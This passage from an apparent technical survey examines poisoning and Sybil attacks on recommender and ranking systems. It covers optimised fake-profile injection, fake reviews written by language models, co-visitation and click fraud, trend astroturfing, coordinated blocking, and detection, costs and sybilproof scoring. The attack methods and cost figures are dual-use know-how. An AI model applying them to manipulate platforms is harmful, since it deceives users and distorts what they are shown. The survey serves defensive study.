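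This attack is larger than the number of accounts suggests. A hundred fake accounts equal only 1.3% of the real users, but each rated all 3,404 films, while a real user rated 134 on average, so the fakes supplied a third as many ratings as all real users combined. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide these odd profiles. They wanted to know whether even a crude attack would show up in the usual accuracy figures, and found that the average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 points on the five-point scale.

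### Planned profiles on a random-walk recommender

Later attacks used short profiles and chose their contents more carefully. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, did this for a recommender that uses random walks, as Pinterest's Pixie does. Its graph links each user to the items they have rated. To make recommendations for user u, the system solves

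p_u = (1 − α) Q p_u + α e_u.

The vector p_u gives the long-run chance of finding a random walker at each node. At each step, the walker returns to u with probability α, which was 0.3 in the main tests. Otherwise it follows a link, chosen with probability proportional to its rating. Q contains these link probabilities, and e_u has a 1 for user u and zeros elsewhere. Among the items u has not yet rated, the system recommends the ten with the highest values in p_u.

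A walker can reach the target through a fake account only if that account has also rated something that real users have rated. These other items are called filler items, and each fake account in the main tests had ten. Fang and colleagues built the accounts one at a time:

1. They treated the new account's ratings of all items as adjustable numbers between zero and the maximum.
2. They measured how far the target t was from users' top-ten lists by adding up g(p_ui − p_ut) for every item i on the list of every user u who had not rated t. The function g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b)) is close to 0 if the target clearly outranks item i and close to 1 if it falls well short, and b sets how sharp the change is.
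3. They adjusted the numbers along the gradient to reduce this total, with a penalty for large values, and kept the ten items with the largest values as filler.
4. They gave the target the top rating and drew each filler rating from a distribution fitted to that item's real ratings.

The next table shows the hit ratio, in percent, for targets with at most five ratings. The film data come from 943 MovieLens users, and the video data from 5,073 users of Amazon's video service.

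| Fake accounts, as a share of real users | Films, random filler | Films, planned filler | Videos, random filler | Videos, planned filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% (9 or 51 accounts) | 0 | 0.42 | 3.17 | 5.76 |
| 5% (47 or 254 accounts) | 0 | 1.31 | 25.0 | 28.5 |

In the video data, 51 planned accounts increased the target's audience from less than one user to about 290, which Fang and colleagues report as a 580-fold rise. But accounts with random filler achieved more than half of this increase, and planning added little when there were 254 accounts. The average video had only 4.5 ratings, so 51 top ratings gave an obscure video more than ten times as many ratings as a typical competitor. In the film data, where the average film had 59 ratings, adding nine made little difference.

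The profiles also worked on matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and each item and predicts a rating from how well the two match. With 1% fake accounts, the hit ratio for randomly chosen videos rose from 0.01% to 41.6%. Choosing the filler items at random gave 41.4%, so planning them added only 0.2 percentage points.

### Surrogates, copied profiles and trial and error

Fang and colleagues assumed in their main tests that the attacker knows the algorithm and sees all the ratings. Later methods need less knowledge or target newer kinds of recommender.

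Many attackers who use fake profiles train a surrogate model. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) describes an attack on neural recommenders in which the attacker creates an account, gives the target item the top rating from it, and trains a surrogate on all the ratings. The attacker then picks the items that the surrogate scores highest for the account and uses them as filler, the other items the account rates. An attacker can also add filler items one by one and stop when the hit ratio starts to fall.

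An attacker can also copy real users' profiles. If two sites offer the same films, the attacker can find users of one site who liked the target film and recreate their public histories on the other. CopyAttack, a method from 2021, learns which profiles to copy. A copied profile looks natural because a real person chose its combination of items. But the attacker needs a second site that has many of the same items and makes its users' histories public.

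An attacker who can observe recommendations can use reinforcement learning instead of the surrogate. PoisonRec (2020) tries a sequence of clicks, measures how often the system then recommends the target, and makes successful sequences more likely. On a live service that updated its recommender once a day, 1,000 successive attempts would take almost three years.

### Attacks on GNN recommenders

LightGCN, a widely used GNN recommender, learns a starting vector for every user and item. In each round, it computes a new vector for each item from the vectors of the users who interacted with it, and updates users' vectors from their items in the same way. A fake profile therefore shifts the vector of every item it interacts with. As in the graph convolutional network from the first section, neighbours with fewer links have more weight, so an account with 10 links has twice the weight of one with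 40. Adding items to a fake profile therefore extends its influence to more items but reduces its effect on each.

This may help to explain a result of Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, who found that longer fake profiles worked better up to a point and then worse. Their main concern was that profiles planned on one surrogate lose much of their effect on other models. Their method, SharpAP, therefore plans against the worst model in the surrogate's neighbourhood:

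minimise over F the maximum of L(θ* + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

F stands for the fake profiles, θ* for the weights that the surrogate learns from real and fake data together, and δ for a small change to those weights. L is the attack's loss, which is lower when the model ranks the targets higher. In each round, the method trains the surrogate, shifts its weights in the direction that raises L most, and adjusts the fake profiles to lower L on the shifted model.

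Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to several older attacks, including RevAdv. They used a matrix-factorisation surrogate and 60 fake accounts among 6,014 MovieLens users. The table shows the percentage of users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20. SGL and SimGCL extend LightGCN with an additional training objective.

| Recommender | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
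| Matrix factorisation | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

SharpAP tripled the attack's gain on LightGCN. Its proof is less convincing than this result because it assumes that the real model's weights lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's. Two models can make the same recommendations with weights that are far apart, since rotating all of a recommender's vectors by the same angle changes the weights but not the recommendations.

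### An attack with 0.05% fake users

Most of the experiments above use fake accounts equal to at least 1% of users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make an attack work with only 0.05%. Their attack promotes the target item through a second item, called the trigger, which is easier to recommend to the users the attacker wants to reach.

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on half of the data, then runs one round of optimisation for each candidate trigger item and picks the one that responds best. Every fake profile includes both the trigger and the target item, so that the recommender learns to associate them. The attacker then adjusts the profiles to minimise two equally weighted losses, one for the trigger and one for the target.

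The table shows hit ratios for the top 20 recommendations, in percent, before and after the attack. The two autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reconstruct users' histories or items' audiences.

| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts | Matrix factorisation | Item autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 5 | 0 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.48 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 4 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
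| Steam games | 31,971 | 7 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |

An older attack with the same number of accounts achieved nothing on the book data. But the gains are small in absolute terms. The hit ratios for books are all multiples of about 0.095%, or 1 in 1,050, which suggests that 0.38% is four successes in 1,050 chances.

The MovieLens result may be noise. Mao and colleagues list the unattacked hit ratios twice, once for each budget they tested, and the two sets differ by up to 0.63 percentage points. For two of the three models, this difference is larger than the gain from the single fake account.

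The attack also works best on users with similar tastes. When the attacker aimed at a random third of users instead of a group with similar histories, the hit ratio for matrix factorisation on the book data fell from 0.38% to 0.01%. Random users have less in common, so a single trigger appeals to fewer of them.

Pairing the same two items in every fake profile gives defenders a pattern to look for. With twice as many fake accounts on the book data, a simple detector had a 0.72 chance of ranking a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained the pair, this chance fell to 0.61, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

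Mao and colleagues caution that their results don't show how the attack would perform on a large commercial platform. With a smaller share of fake users, an attacker needs fewer accounts, but each account still has to get past registration limits, bot detection, checks on the timing of its actions and fraud detection on the graph.

### Fake reviews written by language models

Some recommenders also learn from the text of reviews. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGAN, an attack that adds reviews to the fake ratings. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial language model, writes each review using information about the item and examples of other reviews. A surrogate recommender then estimates how well the fake profiles promote the target, and a detector estimates how genuine they look. The attack uses both scores to improve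 the profiles.

The main comparison is with R-Trojan, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers that used the much older GPT-2. The table shows hit ratios for the top ten recommendations of DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text, with 0.5% fake accounts. Without an attack, the hit ratio was zero.

| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 1,429 | About 7 | 12.2% | 33.2% |
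| Amazon car products | 2,928 | About 15 | 8.1% | 17.8% |
| Yelp | 1,599 | About 8 | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Seven accounts reached a third of all users in the first dataset, but that dataset has only 900 products with about 11 reviews each, so seven more reviews are a large addition. RAGAN also beat R-Trojan on LightGCN, which reads no reviews, by 25.7% to 18.6% with 3% fake accounts. That advantage must come from the choice of items and ratings, so better text may account for only part of the gain on DeepCoNN too.

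It is uncertain how well the profiles would avoid detection on a real platform. Yang and colleagues showed that fake and real profiles overlap in the internal representation of their own detector, which the attack had learned to fool. They did not test the profiles against existing detectors, because most of those use only ratings.

### Does the share of fakes matter, or the number?

A share of 0.05% is 3 accounts among the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, but 50,000 among 100 million users. (IndirectAD used only one account on MovieLens because it calculated its budget from half of the users and rounded down.) At the earlier illustrative cost of $2.58 to $12.90 per useful account, three accounts would cost at most $39, and 50,000 would cost $129,000 to $645,000.

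Whether a larger service requires more fake accounts depends on how the attack reaches people. In the random-walk recommender, suppose that a user has rated a single item, which D real users have rated in total. The attacker has k accounts, and each has rated that item, the target and nine other items. If all ratings are equal, the chance of reaching the target in three steps without a restart is

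(1 − α)³ × k/(D + k) × 1/11.

This formula depends on the fakes' share of the people who rated the item, k/(D + k), and not on the total number of users. With 3 fakes and 30 real users, the share is 1 in 11. If the service grew from 6,040 to 100 million users and the item's audience grew in proportion, to about 500,000, the attacker would need 50,000 accounts to keep the same share. If the item still had only 30 real raters, three accounts would still be enough.

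However, those three accounts would reach only a small community. Ten filler items with 30 fans each have at most 300 fans in total, which is 5% of MovieLens-1M's users but only 0.0003% of the users on a service with 100 million. An attacker may therefore need about the same number of accounts on a service of any size to reach a particular group of hobbyists, but needs many more on a larger service to reach a fixed percentage of all users.

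Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, found that local links matter. They counted three-step paths, which go from a user to an item the user liked, then to another person who liked it, then to a new item that person liked. In a matrix-factorisation model, the number of these paths between a user and an item had a rank correlation of 0.9998 with the predicted score. A correlation this high probably describes averages over groups of user-item pairs rather than individual pairs. A fake account that likes the target item and shares three other liked items with a user adds three paths from that user to the target, however many people use the service.

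Wang and colleagues also point out that some users are harder to reach than others, so an attack that treats all users alike wastes some of its fake accounts. Their method estimates how many fake accounts it would take to reach each user and assigns the available accounts where one more helps most.

Catalogue size also matters, because in a larger catalogue more items compete for the same 20 places. In the main tests by Xie and colleagues, the number of fake accounts was always 1% of the number of users, but the effect on LightGCN varied greatly between datasets. The hit ratios below are for RevAdv with SharpAP, and the last column is the gain multiplied by the number of users. Gowalla was a service on which people shared the places they visited.

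| Dataset | Users | Items | Fake accounts | Hit ratio, before and after | Additional users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,014 | 3,232 | 60 | 4.17% → 6.42% | About 135 |
| Gowalla | 13,149 | 14,007 | 131 | 0.99% → 2.13% | About 150 |
| Amazon books | 52,643 | 91,599 | 526 | 0.158% → 0.188% | About 16 |

The largest group of fake accounts reached the fewest additional users, so neither the number of fake accounts nor their share of all accounts is enough to predict the effect. When Xie and colleagues raised the share in steps from 1% to 9%, the hit ratio on LightGCN grew more on MovieLens than on Gowalla, which they attribute to MovieLens's smaller catalogue. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the length of users' histories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of catalogue size. Removing users at random from one large dataset, while keeping the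 part of the graph around the target intact, would be a better test of how the attack scales.

### Promoting, demoting and degrading

Sellers who promote an obscure product can greatly increase how often it is recommended and still reach few people. When Xie and colleagues chose targets from the less popular 80% of films, RevAdv with SharpAP nearly doubled the hit ratio on LightGCN, from 0.46% to 0.88%. For targets from the most popular 20%, the hit ratio rose from 8.1% to 13.3%.

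Demoting a rival item can be harder than promoting one. In a system that learns only from clicks, an attacker cannot click to show dislike. Fang and colleagues treat demotion as a form of promotion, in which the attacker pushes other items above the rival. An item in third place drops out of a top-ten list only after eight others overtake it. Where users give ratings, an attacker can also rate the rival badly, which worked in most of Lam and Riedl's 2004 experiments. But when the fake accounts rated the other films at random, the item-based algorithm recommended the targets more than four times as often as before, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

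Some attackers may want to make the whole service worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that a competing platform would have this motive. Such an attack might take a lot of data. In the 2004 experiments, fake accounts that supplied a quarter of all ratings barely changed overall accuracy, although their purpose was to move 22 films. An account may be able to do more damage in a federated recommender, where users' devices train the model and send back changes to it. The survey explains that an attacker can send harmful changes directly to such a system instead of producing them through clicks.

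### Costs that simulations leave out

In a simulation, every link in a fake profile is free. This is realistic for clicks, but not for a recommender that learns from purchases. A merchant who buys their own product loses only the platform's commission and the delivery cost, because the rest of the money comes back to them, but they pay full price for filler items from other sellers.

Suppose the target costs $20, the commission is 15% and delivery costs $5. Each fake purchase of the target costs the merchant $8. If each profile also needs ten filler items at $15 each, its total cost is $158, far more than the account. Three profiles would cost $474, and 50,000 would cost $7.9 million. The attacker could choose cheaper filler or return the goods, but cheap items may have the wrong audience, and the shop can ignore returned orders.

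A shop can also accept reviews only from verified buyers. An attacker must then pay for each link between a fake profile and an item, even if the recommender learns from ratings rather than sales. In the book experiment in the last table, each of the 526 fake profiles could contain up to 57 items. If each item required a $10 purchase, the attack would cost about $300,000 and reach 16 additional users.

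Filtering out suspected fakes reduces the effect further, but real users flagged by mistake would lose their personal recommendations. Fang and colleagues trained a detector on 150 real profiles and 150 fakes from the same attack, which is more help than a platform would normally have. On the video data with 1% fake accounts, it caught about 40 of the 51 fakes, and the hit ratio for randomly chosen targets fell from 6.25% to 1.97%. It also flagged about 370 real users, or about nine for every fake it caught.

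Services may also ignore accounts with little activity, as VK and Snapchat do. Researchers often do the same when they prepare a dataset. Mao and colleagues removed users with fewer than five actions and items with fewer than five responses from their Amazon and Steam data. Their tests therefore don't cover brand-new products, which many sellers would most want to promote.

Simulations normally retrain the recommender as soon as the fake profiles are in place and measure the result once. On a real service, the accounts have to avoid removal until the next update, and they have to renew their links if old ones expire. On Meta's graph, where links last about a day, 500 accounts that each need 11 links would have to renew about 5,500 links a day.

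A single measurement also leaves out how real users respond. If people who see the promoted item buy it, their purchases add real links to the graph, which can keep the item in the recommendations after the platform removes the fake profiles. Merchants who pay for fake clicks on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, may be hoping for this effect. If people ignore the item, a recommender that learns from ignored recommendations will show it less often, and the attacker has to keep paying for new fake activity.

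## What attackers have done on live platforms

Most of the experiments described so far used copies of public datasets, where nobody bans fake accounts. A few researchers have tested attacks on live services, and companies and academics have documented others that real attackers carried out. In several of these cases, the attacker needed few or no links to real users.

### Tying an item to a popular one

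In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, reported tests on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". The graph behind such a list has items as nodes. The weight w_ij of a link counts how often people visited items i and j together, and w_i counts all visits to item i. YouTube's engineers had published their formula for the similarity of two videos:

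s_ij = w_ij / (w_i w_j).

To put a target t on the list of another item a, called the anchor, an attacker visits both repeatedly. Suppose item k holds the last place on the anchor's list, and a share r of k's visits were together with the anchor. Each fake co-visit adds one to the visits that the target and anchor share, and one to each item's total. After m fake co-visits, the target overtakes k if

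(w_at + m) / (w_t + m) > r, or m > (r w_t − w_at) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.1, a target with 1,000 views, none shared with the anchor, needs 112 fake co-visits. One with 100 views needs 12, although YouTube's published design left out videos with very few views. The attacker then has to choose the anchors that would bring the most viewers for a limited number of fake visits. Yang and colleagues solved this as an optimisation problem, and in simulations their solution beat choosing anchors at random or by popularity.

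In the live tests, the researchers spent about a week estimating figures the sites kept private and three weeks attacking from a single server. On each site they tried to promote 20 items and demote 20 others. On YouTube, a promoted video appeared on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. YouTube's system could learn from visitors who hadn't logged in, so the attack there apparently needed no accounts. On eBay, which gave more weight to registered users, they used 10 fake accounts. On LinkedIn they used five real people's accounts, and a promoted profile appeared on about 15 more lists.

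The 200 or so anchor videos had already been viewed more than 600,000 times in total, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many people saw or clicked on the promoted video. They also didn't attack recommendation lists based on purchases, because buying the items would have cost too much. By then, Google had described a neural recommender for YouTube, and the researchers didn't know whether their attack would work on it.

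Attackers have used a similar method on Taobao. In the "ride item's coattails" attack, people click on popular products and on a low-quality one so that the recommender treats the products as related. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented the first techniques designed to detect this attack. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), written partly by employees of Taobao's owner, Alibaba, describes the attackers as organised groups of crowd workers. These workers control only their own clicks.

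One of the Taobao graphs in the 2023 study has about 996,000 customers, 382,000 products and 3.1 million links. Experts and simple rules labelled 0.62% of the links (about 19,000) as fraudulent and 3.53% as legitimate. The other 96% are unlabelled, so the true share of fake clicks is unknown.

Many of the known fake clicks were easy to find. One simple method repeatedly removes customers and products with few links and flags every remaining click as fake. With the best cut-offs, it found 78% of the labelled fraud, and 84% of the labelled clicks it flagged were fraudulent. The test favoured this method because the researchers had automatically labelled a click as normal if the customer or the product had only one link. Their own model, which also used data about customers and products, found 98% of the labelled fraud.

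This is good evidence that the attack happens on Taobao, but weaker evidence of its effect. Yu and colleagues measured how well detectors find the fake clicks, not how many recommendations or sales the clicks produced.

### Making a topic trend

Twitter's trends list showed words and hashtags that were suddenly popular. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, updated 2021) found that attackers in Turkey were fabricating trends on a large scale. Hundreds of accounts would post the same phrase, padded with random words, within a few minutes and then delete the posts. Twitter refreshed the list every five minutes but didn't check whether the posts still existed. In 71% of the cases with precise timing, the attackers had deleted every post before the phrase reached the list.

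The researchers studied the attackers by signing up an account for a free-follower scheme that stole passwords. Over six months, the attackers used the account to post and delete 563 tweets.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, about 108,000 accounts promoted more than 19,000 phrases. In the summer of 2019, fabricated trends made up 47% of the top five in Turkey on an average day, and about a fifth of the top ten worldwide. The fabricated trends typically appeared about five minutes after the posts, while other trends took a median of 63 minutes. An estimated 95% of attacks on hashtags succeeded, but the detection method could only recognise attacks with roughly 400 posts or more, so it would have missed smaller ones that failed.

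Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Of 1,031 sampled accounts that were still active, 486 had recent, original posts and conversations that looked human. Elmas and colleagues contacted 13 owners and confirmed that somebody else had partial control of their accounts. They expected such accounts to confuse detectors that rely on links, because the accounts have real friends. But the attack didn't use those friendships, since the posts alone were enough to create a trend.

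The attackers charged customers to make topics trend. The same group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for Turkey's ruling party and 80 for its main rival. Betting sites were also frequent customers.

Removing the accounts didn't stop the attacks. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, extended the count to 212,000 accounts and found at least six mass purges since 2018. After the purges, the attackers quickly switched to other accounts created years earlier. In February 2023, 200 accounts were enough to put a phrase at the top of the Turkish trends list and in eighth place worldwide. The researchers had told Twitter about the weakness in 2019 and 2020. Twitter could have countered the method, whichever accounts the attackers used, by ignoring deleted posts when it ranked trends.

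This is the best-documented case of manipulation by real attackers, because the researchers could see the posts, the deletions and the resulting trends. But the attackers targeted a system that detects bursts of posts, and nothing in the study suggests that the system learned from a graph.

### What happens to bought engagement

NATO StratCom COE has bought fake engagement since 2019 to test how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers used 28 of their own fake accounts to publish 126 posts on seven platforms, then bought comments, likes, shares and views from ten sellers. About 30,000 accounts delivered roughly 99,000 of these actions. The study reports a cost of €252, but it reports the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so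 the price per action is uncertain.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VK | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average weights each platform equally, regardless of how many of the accounts it had. User reports were less effective. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days.

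Removing an account doesn't always undo what it did. VK removed nearly all of the accounts, but much of their engagement stayed online. Injection experiments assume that a fake node survives until it takes effect, but if a platform keeps counting a deleted account's likes, the attacker may need the account only long enough to like the post. However, a public like count doesn't show what the recommender uses. A company could drop a deleted account's links from its graph and leave the count unchanged.

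The test measured whether fake engagement was delivered and whether it was removed, so it can show that fake engagement is available and often lasts. It did not measure whether the platforms then recommended the posts to more people.

The researchers also reached people without misleading a recommender. They bought accounts that were ready to place advertisements and spent €130 on advertisements that received 206,234 views. The platform shows advertisements for a fee, so the attacker needs no followers or fake clicks.

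Most buyers of fake engagement seem to want money rather than political influence. In the 2019 test, NATO StratCom COE judged that more than 90% of purchases were commercial, although buyers also promoted 721 political pages and 52 government pages. In 2025 the accounts still mainly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, but the share of political material had grown.

### Coordinated blocks and votes

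An attacker may want to hide an account rather than promote one. CVE-2023-29218, the entry mentioned earlier from NIST's vulnerability database, describes one way to do this. A group of accounts unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports a target on Twitter, which lowers the target's reputation score and can make Twitter recommend it less. None of these actions needs the target's consent, but an account can only unfollow someone it already follows.

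Security researcher Federico Andres Lois noticed the weakness in Twitter's published code, according to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023). Elon Musk, who then ran Twitter, responded by offering a million dollars for the conviction of whoever was behind the botnets.

According to the database entry, attackers used the method in March and April 2023. The entry doesn't include their names, the number of accounts they used or how far anyone's score fell. Twitter released the code at the end of March, so some of these attackers may have acted before they could read it. People can guess without seeing the code that blocks and reports hurt an account.

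NIST now marks the entry as disputed. Twitter replied that the effect of blocks and reports on ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". The reply has some merit because blocks from real users are useful evidence that an account is unpleasant, but the rule also lets a coordinated group harm an account that ordinary users like. A platform could keep the rule and give less weight to blocks from new accounts or blocks that arrive in a sudden burst.

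Fake accounts can also cast votes. Digg, a site where users vote on links and posts, closed its open beta in March 2026. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts but still couldn't trust that the votes were genuine. The company also gave other reasons for closing. Fake votes have more effect on a young site because it has few genuine votes to outweigh them.

### Networks that Meta removed

Some of the largest known attacker networks reached people without befriending them. The gift-card fraudsters described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) posted pictures mostly in large public Facebook groups, where strangers would see them. They contacted people who reacted, so they didn't have to send friend requests at random. They told these people they had won a prize and asked for a fee to release it.

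Many of the posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, as advertisers do. If so, the operators could see which posts drew the most replies and make more like them. This trial-and-error optimisation would depend on how people responded and wouldn't require any knowledge of Meta's models.

Networks that try to influence politics often need an audience that trusts them, which is hard to get. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe an Iranian network in which "creators", such as fake political scientists, published posts and "amplifiers" spread them. The network began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it late that year, before it had built a genuine audience.

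A Russian operation called Doppelganger has lasted much longer. It still places political advertisements aimed at France and Germany, and it expanded to Hungary before that country's election. After years of removals, its operators moved from one high-volume campaign to several smaller ones, with separate efforts aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta concludes that disruption makes attackers' work harder but rarely stops them for good.

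Meta can see devices, registrations and private links, so its evidence about who ran a network is probably stronger than what an outsider could collect. Meta is also the only source for most of these details. Its reports describe how these networks operated and whom they targeted, but not how they changed the output of any recommender.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Scale | Aged or real accounts | Ranking rule exploited | Planned against a graph |
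|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' fake co-visits | About 2,400 every 12 hours on YouTube | Five real accounts on LinkedIn | Items visited together are similar | Yes, an item graph |
| Taobao click fraud | About 19,000 labelled links in one dataset | Crowd workers | Products clicked together are related | No evidence |
| Fabricated Twitter trends | 212,000 accounts over several years | Both | Deleted posts still counted | No evidence |
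| Bought engagement | About 30,000 accounts in one test | Unknown | Popular posts may rank higher | No evidence |
| Coordinated blocks on Twitter | Unknown | Unknown | Blocks and reports lower a score | No evidence |
| Digg votes | Tens of thousands of banned accounts | Unknown | Votes raise a post | No evidence |
| Meta's gift-card network | More than 500,000 accounts and pages | Unknown | Public groups show posts to strangers | No evidence |

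In these cases, volume and coordination mattered more than a clever choice of links. Most of the attackers also relied on actions that need no consent, such as clicks, posts, votes and blocks. In the earlier matrix for a follow network, they would fill in F, the links from their own accounts to others, and leave B, the links from genuine users to those accounts, almost empty. Injection attacks on user-item graphs are therefore closer to recorded behaviour than attacks that assume hundreds of accepted friend requests.

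Attackers use real or aged accounts where platforms remove new ones. The Turkish attackers used stolen accounts and replaced banned accounts with old ones, and the dormant accounts from Pakistan may have been kept for sale to buyers who also needed older accounts. Using established accounts is closer to graph modification than to node injection, but the attackers mostly used them to post and click, not to change the accounts' friendships.

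Attackers benefited from knowing how a platform ranked content, and what they needed to know was often simple. The Turkish attackers knew, or had discovered, that deleted posts still counted toward trends. They may also have faked locations to make a phrase look popular nationwide. Attacked trends accounted for 78% of the trend-related tweets that carried a location, but only 25% of all trend-related tweets. A seller who wants to manipulate Taobao's recommendations needs to know only that the site recommends products people click on together.

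Only Yang and colleagues, who were researchers, clearly optimised an attack against a graph. They attacked a table of co-visits with a published formula rather than a graph neural network (GNN). None of the real attackers is known to have trained a surrogate GNN or calculated gradients, which agrees with what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishing pages.

One likely reason is that simpler methods already worked. An attacker who can create a trend with 200 accounts gains little from a surrogate model. Limited money may be another reason. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which contributed to the 2026 study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, traced payments to one Russia-based seller and estimated that it received about $265,000 in two years. That would pay for cheap accounts more easily than for a research team, although the seller may have had other income, and AI tools are making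 such research cheaper.

### The attacks nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample of all attacks, because they include only those that somebody detected or disclosed. Suppose attackers carry out 900 crude attacks and 100 carefully planned ones, and platforms detect 90% of the crude attacks but only 5% of the planned ones. The record would then contain 810 crude attacks and five planned ones, so planned attacks would make up about 0.6% of known cases but 10% of all attacks.

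Detection methods find some kinds of attack more easily than others. The study of Turkish trends looked for random words and rapid deletions, so it would miss an attacker who wrote sensible posts and left them online. Taobao's experts could label only the clicks they recognised as fake, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could test only the services that sellers openly offered. Published attacks by researchers are also a biased sample, because failed attempts to manipulate a website are less likely to become papers.

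Platforms that disclose an attack rarely say which model it affected. A removed network of accounts might have changed friend suggestions, the ranking of posts, a fraud score or nothing. An attacker could also have influenced a GNN by accident. For example, fake clicks meant to make a product look popular become links in the graph if the company trains its GNN on clicks.

After removing a network of fake accounts, a company could measure the network's effect by running the same model on the graph with and without those accounts' links and counting how many recommendations or verdicts change. For a poisoning attack, it would also have to retrain the model without those links. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the private links nor the model.

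## How much harm a limited number of fake accounts can do

A company can measure the damage a network of fake accounts did after removing it. For some ranking rules, recommenders and classifiers, there is a proof that the damage can't exceed a limit known in advance, however cleverly the attacker uses the accounts. Each proof assumes there is something the attacker can't freely increase, and the guarantee no longer applies if that assumption is false.

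### Reputation rules and copied networks

A reputation rule turns a graph of who trusts whom into a score for each node. In 2005 Cheng and Friedman asked which rules an attacker can't manipulate with Sybil accounts. In the attack they considered, as Loiseau (2016) describes it in *Network Economics*, one node creates several others and divides its incoming trust among them, but the total trust from outside stays the same. In the earlier matrix for a follow network, the attacker can fill in F and C at will but can't add to B.

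A scoring rule is value-sybilproof if none of the attacker's nodes can end up with a higher score than the attacker had before adding fake ones. It is rank-sybilproof if none of them can overtake an honest node that was ahead of the attacker. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on which node is which. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof, except trivial ones such as giving every node the same score.

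In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network by creating one fake node for every real one and linking the fakes in the same way. The fake copy of the top-ranked node then has exactly the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score, and the attacker's node ties for first place. Copying a whole network may be impractical, but Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof on every graph, even if the attacker can add only one node.

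This result does not apply if the platform measures reputation from a node it trusts, as SybilRank does with accounts that staff have checked. A fake copy of the network has no trusted node, so the accounts in it no longer match the originals.

One such rule treats trust as a link's capacity and scores each node by the maximum flow that can reach it from the trusted node. This is value-sybilproof, because all flow to the attacker's nodes has to enter through the existing links from outside, and their capacity hasn't changed. It isn't rank-sybilproof. Suppose node v receives a flow of 1.5, and node w receives 1 directly and another 1 through v. Node w is ahead by 2 to 1.5. If v splits into one node that receives the trust and another that holds the link to w, with no link between them, w's score falls to 1 and v's first node, still at 1.5, overtakes it.

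PathRank, which ranks nodes by their shortest path from the trusted node, meets both standards. The attacker can't shorten its own path, because that path has to enter through an existing link. Any node ahead of the attacker has a shorter path, which can't run through the attacker, so splitting into fake accounts doesn't affect it.

An attacker can still gain influence under this guarantee. For example, an attacker in 50th place can create 1,000 Sybil accounts that rank just behind it, ahead of every honest node that was in 51st place or lower. None of them has overtaken a node that was ahead of the attacker, but if the platform counts votes from the top 2,000 accounts, the attacker now has about half the votes.

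### How much PageRank a fake node adds

PageRank is symmetric, so it is vulnerable to Sybils, and Cheng and Friedman calculated how vulnerable in 2006. PageRank follows a random walker who takes a link from the current node with probability c, usually about 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* (Du, Shi and Zhao, 2007) uses the fact that a node's PageRank is 1 divided by the average number of steps the walker takes to return to it. An attacker's out-links can shorten this average by sending the walker straight back after it leaves the attacker's node, but they can't make a walker from elsewhere arrive any sooner.

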